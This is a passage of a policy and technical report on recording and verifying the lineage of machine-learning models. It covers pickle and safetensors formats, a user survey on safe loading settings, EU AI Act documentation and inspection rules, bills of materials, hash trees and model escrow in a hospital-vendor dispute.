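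The other 1,207 repositories contained nothing the loader would reject. Their files presumably hold mostly tensors and simple values, which should be fairly easy to convert to safetensors. This suggests that more of the popular pickle-only models remain in that format because of inertia than because of technical need.

When a model uses classes that the restricted loader doesn't allow, a library's maintainers may turn off the restriction for everyone, as the maintainers of the text-processing library flair have done. One flair model, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its imports as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless, which few users would do.

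Moving to a data-only format can also mean losing information. Safetensors leaves out a custom model's architecture and much of a training checkpoint, and other formats have gaps too:

- XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a model as JSON, but the file omits some training settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree. Its developers recommend pickle for anyone who needs the whole object, though users can also supply the missing settings themselves.
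- Developers can convert scikit-learn models to ONNX, but the converter doesn't support many of the available model types.

The lost information is often part of the training lineage. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that stored their weights in a safe format but came with an extra file of training settings in pickle, an unsafe format. An examiner who deleted every pickle file as a precaution would lose some of the best evidence of a model's origin.

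### How safe users feel

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports a survey of 62 people, recruited through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies. The invitations did not mention that the survey was about security. The 53 respondents who had loaded or shared models before looked at four short scripts that load a shared model and rated how comfortable they would be running each one, from 1 to 10.

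| Loading setting | Average comfort | Worried about hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted loader off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted loader on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

People were most comfortable with Keras's safe mode, even though the same researchers had found several ways around it. The name may have helped, since "safe mode" sounds more reassuring than "weights only", PyTorch's name for its restricted setting. But the scripts also differed in other ways, such as the PyTorch setting requiring users to provide the model's code themselves, which may have seemed like another risk. Showing people the same script with only the label changed would be a fairer test of the name.

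Almost half of the respondents didn't mention hidden code as a concern when the PyTorch script loaded an unrestricted pickle file. If that is typical, many people may keep using pickle because they don't know about the danger. Of the 53 respondents, 39 said that loading from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files, would make them more comfortable. But in the researchers' test, the hub labelled two malicious files "Safe" because none of its scanners could read their format.

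The researchers describe the results as indicative because few people took part. The survey measured people's reactions to example scripts. The researchers did not check which settings participants use at work or ask why they save models in one format instead of another.

### Old models in current software

Code on GitHub gives some evidence of what developers do. Nguyen and colleagues searched it for the names of the 16,977 models in Protect AI's database and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 projects. A small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative appears in 449 projects, and other developers have made 24 fine-tuned models from it. Only four of those had moved to safetensors, and the other 20 kept the older `.bin` format. An older format can easily persist this way, when developers fine-tune a model and save the result in the format of the original.

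A model's name in a project doesn't show that anybody runs that code. The model mentioned most often in the search was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Still, some of the code is worrying. One project downloads a saved model and loads it with PyTorch's restrictions explicitly turned off. Others let the transformers library run Python files from the model's repository, a risk that switching to safetensors wouldn't remove.

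Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of loading these models. None of the patterns they found included a check of where the model came from, so such checks are evidently not routine. However, their method looks for common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers, and a company might check its models outside the code that loads them.

People are also slow to update their software. After Keras released version 3.9.0, which fixed serious security flaws, versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most of the newer ones. Automated systems may account for some of those downloads, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* does not treat the figures as proof. If the figures reflect real use, library developers have to keep supporting old formats long after better ones appear.

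A common format with fields for lineage would probably spread much as safetensors did. Developers would adopt it fastest where a library wrote it by default or a tool converted their files, and the old files would remain alongside the new ones. Filling in the lineage fields would be harder than spreading the format, because a conversion tool can copy the weights from an old file but would have to leave the training data field blank if nobody recorded that information when the model was made.

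## What laws, standards bodies and companies ask for

A law could require developers to record a model's training data while they still know what it was, keep the model, let officials examine it, or store it in a particular file format. A developer can do any one of these without the others, and even a thorough description won't help an investigator test a model if nobody kept the weights. The EU's AI Act, California's law on advanced AI models and official guidance on bills of materials deal mostly with descriptions, and none of them prescribes a file format for the model.

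### Describing a model under the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include large language models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a company that puts such a model on the EU market must "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation" and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process and the origin of the data. The only format it mentions is that of the model's inputs and outputs.

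The EU AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from its technical documentation requirements if their weights, architecture and usage information are "made publicly available", unless the models fall into its systemic-risk category. Investigators can therefore download an exempt model's weights, but its developer may have no technical documentation. Developers of closed models must have this documentation but don't release the weights.

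The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories can fill in a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*, which is the closest thing in EU policy to a common record.

| Field | What the company enters | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model authenticity | Evidence such as a hash of the files, or the web address of a service, "where available" | Authorities |
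| Model dependencies | Names and versions of the general-purpose models it came from | Authorities and firms that build on the model |
| Architecture | A general description, about 20 words | Authorities and firms that build on the model |
| Training process | The main steps and choices, about 400 words | Authorities |
| Data provenance | Ticked categories, such as web crawling or user data | Authorities and firms that build on the model |

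The form would help an investigator decide what to request, but it is a weak basis for checking a model. A web address identifies a service, and the company can replace the model behind it without changing the address. The dependencies field lists names and versions but not hashes. Firms that build on the model also don't get the authenticity evidence through the form, although they may be the ones with a downloaded copy to check.

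A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and takes on these duties needs to document only its own changes. In the earlier example, Birch would describe its training on patient notes, and an investigator would have to get the rest from Alder.

Signatories promise to keep old versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market. They make no such promise about the weights, so a company could delete the model and keep only its documentation. They also promise to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", but that wording doesn't mention deliberate alterations, which would matter more in a dispute.

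The hospital's classifier is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model. It might fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, most of which don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Annex IV* again requires only a description, in this case of "all the forms in which the AI system is placed on the market". Article 73 comes closest to requiring that a model be preserved. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This could stop a vendor from quietly overwriting the evidence, though it doesn't oblige the vendor to keep earlier versions. Medical devices also have their own incident rules, so Article 73 might not cover the hospital's case.

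### The Commission's power to inspect

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether its provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which other programs can query the model.

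Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, access may include the model's weights, the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its state during use. This is close to what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call a white-box investigation, which few outsiders get.

Each request must specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" of access. The Commission could presumably use this to ask for weights in safetensors in a particular case, but the regulation sets no general format for models. It does set a format for providers' written replies to the Commission's preliminary findings, which must use A4 pages and at least 12-point type and run to no more than 50 pages.

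Some of the procedural rules could affect a model file. The Commission treats a digital submission as not received if it is unusable or contains malware. A harmless pickle file might be treated this way if a scanner wrongly flagged it, though the sender would get a chance to correct the problem. Documents also need a qualified electronic signature, a type with special legal standing in the EU, but it isn't clear whether a weights file counts as a document.

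The Commission may also order a provider to switch off any logging that tracks the Commission's access. This keeps the evaluation confidential, but it also removes a record of what the evaluators did to the model. The Commission would have to keep its own record to defend its findings if they were challenged.

The largest gap is that the regulation does not require providers to keep a model's weights for the period in which the Commission can impose a fine. That period is normally five years, but investigative steps can extend it to ten, or longer if a court case suspends it. If a provider deletes a retired model in the third year, before anyone asks for it, the Commission may have nothing to inspect.

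### California and the bills of materials

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with an extremely large amount of computation to publish a report when they release a new model. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require them to keep the weights or give investigators access to them. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force.

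Governments have also issued guidance on bills of materials. In May, the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems, following a general statement of goals the year before. The recommended entries include a hash value, the algorithm that produced it, and information about the datasets. SecurityWeek quotes the agencies' caution that the elements "are not mandatory". In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects the document to change as AI develops.

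In July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in several other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a separate list that covers software in general. The new entries listed by ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security centre, include a hash for each component, the signature of the bill's author, and the name and version of the bill's data format. An examiner could learn from the last entry that the bill was in CycloneDX, but not whether the model was in pickle.

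| Text | Describe the model | Keep | Give access | Model file format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Required | Current documentation | Documentation, on request | None |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories | Old documentation, for 10 years | Documentation, on request | None |
| AI Act, Article 92, and the July 2026 regulation | No | No | Required on request; can include weights | None in general |
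| California's law | Required | Unredacted information, for five years | No access to the model | None |
| G7 and CISA lists | Recommended | No | No | None |

The Commission could change the EU's documentation requirements without a new law, because the AI Act lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops. For example, it could require the documentation to include a hash of the weights, which would be a much smaller step than prescribing a file format.

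### Who controls the formats

A government that wanted a common format would have to work with the groups that maintain the existing ones.

| Format | Who controls it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | A project of the PyTorch Foundation | Maintainers review proposals in a public code repository |
| ONNX | A project of LF AI & Data, with an elected steering committee | Working groups review proposals, including new operators |
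| GGUF | The ggml project | Maintainers review proposals in a public code repository |
| Pickle | Python's core developers | Public proposals for changes to Python |

Hugging Face controlled safetensors until March 2026, when it contributed the format to the Linux Foundation, the parent body of the PyTorch Foundation, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Rival companies may find it easier to build on a format that none of them owns, but the Linux Foundation can't force anyone to fill in the metadata fields.

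The Linux Foundation is also the parent body of LF AI & Data, the SPDX project and the group behind OMS, but these groups have not produced a single shared specification. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025), a standard for how open a model release is, recommends that the architecture and the weights "SHOULD be distributed separately", so that people can study, change and reuse each without the other. Another reason is that weights are data, which ordinary software licences suit poorly. The recommendation fits a signed manifest covering several files better than a format that puts everything in one file.

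### How overlapping specifications cause delay

Having several specifications for the same job also slows agreement. CoSAI describes four ways to write a manifest of a model's files: an in-toto statement, an SPDX bill of materials, a C2PA manifest, and the format for Docker images, which package software to run on different machines. It also describes three envelopes for joining a manifest to its signature. In theory, that allows 12 combinations, not counting different kinds of keys. A hospital whose software reads only one combination can't check the signature on a vendor's model that uses another.

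CoSAI suggests adding software that translates between the formats. The original signature doesn't cover the translation, just as it doesn't cover a converted model, so somebody has to either keep the original manifest with the translation or sign the translation and become another party the hospital must trust.

The C2PA specification lets a developer attach a separate manifest to each file of a large model or use a single manifest for the whole model. A tool written for one approach won't necessarily handle the other.

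Companies also have reason to wait. NVIDIA already signs its catalogue with OMS and would have to rebuild part of its publishing system if the industry chose something else. A company that hasn't started can avoid that risk by waiting until the industry settles on a standard, but if enough companies wait, that will take a long time. CoSAI recommends OMS, which seems sensible for signatures, but the recommendation isn't binding.

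A shared list of fields may come sooner, because the G7 elements and the EU form already overlap on hashes, licences and training data.

### Secrecy, and who pays

Developers of closed models don't distribute weights, so a better file format would make no difference to outsiders. These developers also have reasons to keep lineage secret. The mixture of training data and the order of training steps may be valuable to a competitor, datasets can contain personal information, and a list of sources can help someone sue the developer for using copyrighted material. Sharif's draft puts the damages at stake in pending cases at more than $4 billion as of March 2026, but gives no breakdown.

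A developer's list of training document hashes can still reveal which documents it used or what they contain. A publisher with an exact copy of a file can hash it and look for the same value in the list. Someone could also uncover a short patient record by hashing many likely combinations of name, birth date and diagnosis until one matched. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this guessing.

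Sharif's draft proposes that developers publish only the root of a hash tree, like the one in Berghoff's record. With four documents, the calculation is:

```
left  = H(hash of A, hash of B)
right = H(hash of C, hash of D)
root  = H(left, right)
```

To prove that B was in the collection, the developer gives an auditor B, the hash of A and the value of "right". The auditor hashes B, recomputes the root and compares it with the published one, without seeing A, C or D. Even with the 15 million documents in Sharif's sample record, a proof for one document needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

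A tree like this can prove that a document was included, but it provides no short proof that one was left out. The developer also has to produce the proof and would have little reason to volunteer it in a copyright case, so a court would need to order it.

Small publishers have a different problem, because they would do the work and somebody else would benefit. Suppose 10,000 volunteers like Cedar each spend an hour on a lineage record, and one of those records later saves an investigator 500 hours. The volunteers have spent 20 times as many hours as they saved. If software fills in most of each record and a volunteer spends only a minute checking it, the total falls to about 167 hours, and the records save more time than they take. These numbers are invented, and whether real records would save time overall depends on how often investigations happen, which nobody has measured.

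CoSAI argues that producers who sign their models will earn more trust and a larger share of the market, but it offers no sales figures to support this. The argument might persuade a company that sells to hospitals or banks, though volunteers have no market share to gain.

### A dispute with the vendor

People commonly propose addressing the problem of secrecy by having developers disclose their records only to a regulator, publish hashes without the contents, or deposit the weights with a third party. All three are harder to rely on when the model's owner is a party to the dispute.

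Suppose the hospital rents its classifier as an online service and sues the vendor after the deaths. The vendor insists that the model did not change between the hospital's approval and the deaths. The vendor has since updated the service, and it holds all the weights and training records.

**Disclosure to a regulator.** If the vendor had filed its lineage record with a regulator before the deaths, it couldn't rewrite that record to suit its defence. But the hospital might never see the record. The European Commission's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't cover this classifier, but they show how restricted access can be. The company under investigation gets access to the case file, though only its outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted documents. A firm that complained can comment before the Commission closes the case, but has no similar right to the file. Anyone who obtains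 documents this way may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. The hospital would probably have to ask its own court to order disclosure from the vendor.

The court could borrow one part of the Commission's procedure and let independent experts examine the weights on secure premises under a confidentiality agreement. This would keep the vendor's secrets reasonably safe, and the hospital would no longer have to accept the vendor's analysis.

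The vendor could publish a dated hash of the weights for every version it releases. If the court later ordered it to produce the version in use when the patients died, an expert could use the hash to check that the vendor had not handed over a corrected copy. Publishing the hash would cost very little and reveal practically nothing about the weights, so a vendor seems to have no good reason to refuse. But if the vendor has deleted the weights, they can't be recovered from the hash. The vendor could also have published the hash of one model and served another.

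**Escrow.** An escrow agent is a third party that holds something and releases it under agreed conditions. Software customers sometimes use one so they can get the source code if a supplier goes bankrupt. Here, the vendor would deposit each version of the classifier before using it, and the agent would release a copy if a court ordered it. The court could then get the evidence even if the vendor lost its own copy or refused to hand it over.

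The expert could also test whether the deposited model was the one in use by running the hospital's logged patient records through it. If it reproduced thousands of the original recommendations, it would very probably be the same model. If it didn't, the vendor might have deposited the wrong model, or the preprocessing might have differed. The deposit would therefore have to include the preprocessing code, settings and software versions as well as the weights.

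Theft is the most serious objection to escrow, since an agent with many companies' weights would be an attractive target. Encryption helps, but if only the vendor has the key, the vendor can still block the investigation. The vendor could split the key between the agent and another independent party, so that neither could read the weights alone. Storage is a smaller problem for a classifier than for the largest language models, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes per version.

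For the hospital, published hashes and escrow would work best together. The expert could test the copy held in escrow, and the hash would show that this copy was the version the vendor had announced. Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires escrow, so the hospital would have had to put it in the contract when it first rented the service.

### Duties on paper

Legal texts don't show how many developers comply with them. Under the AI Act, developers give most of the technical documentation to authorities on request and in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has a complete record or none. According to the EU's own text, adherence to its code isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance" either. A signatory might even leave the authenticity field blank without breaking its promise, since the form requires that evidence only "where available".

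The Commission's enforcement powers are only two months old. As the AI Office uses them, it could report how many of the forms it requests contain a hash and, where a company distributes its weights, how many of those hashes match the downloadable files. It could publish these figures without naming companies or revealing secrets.
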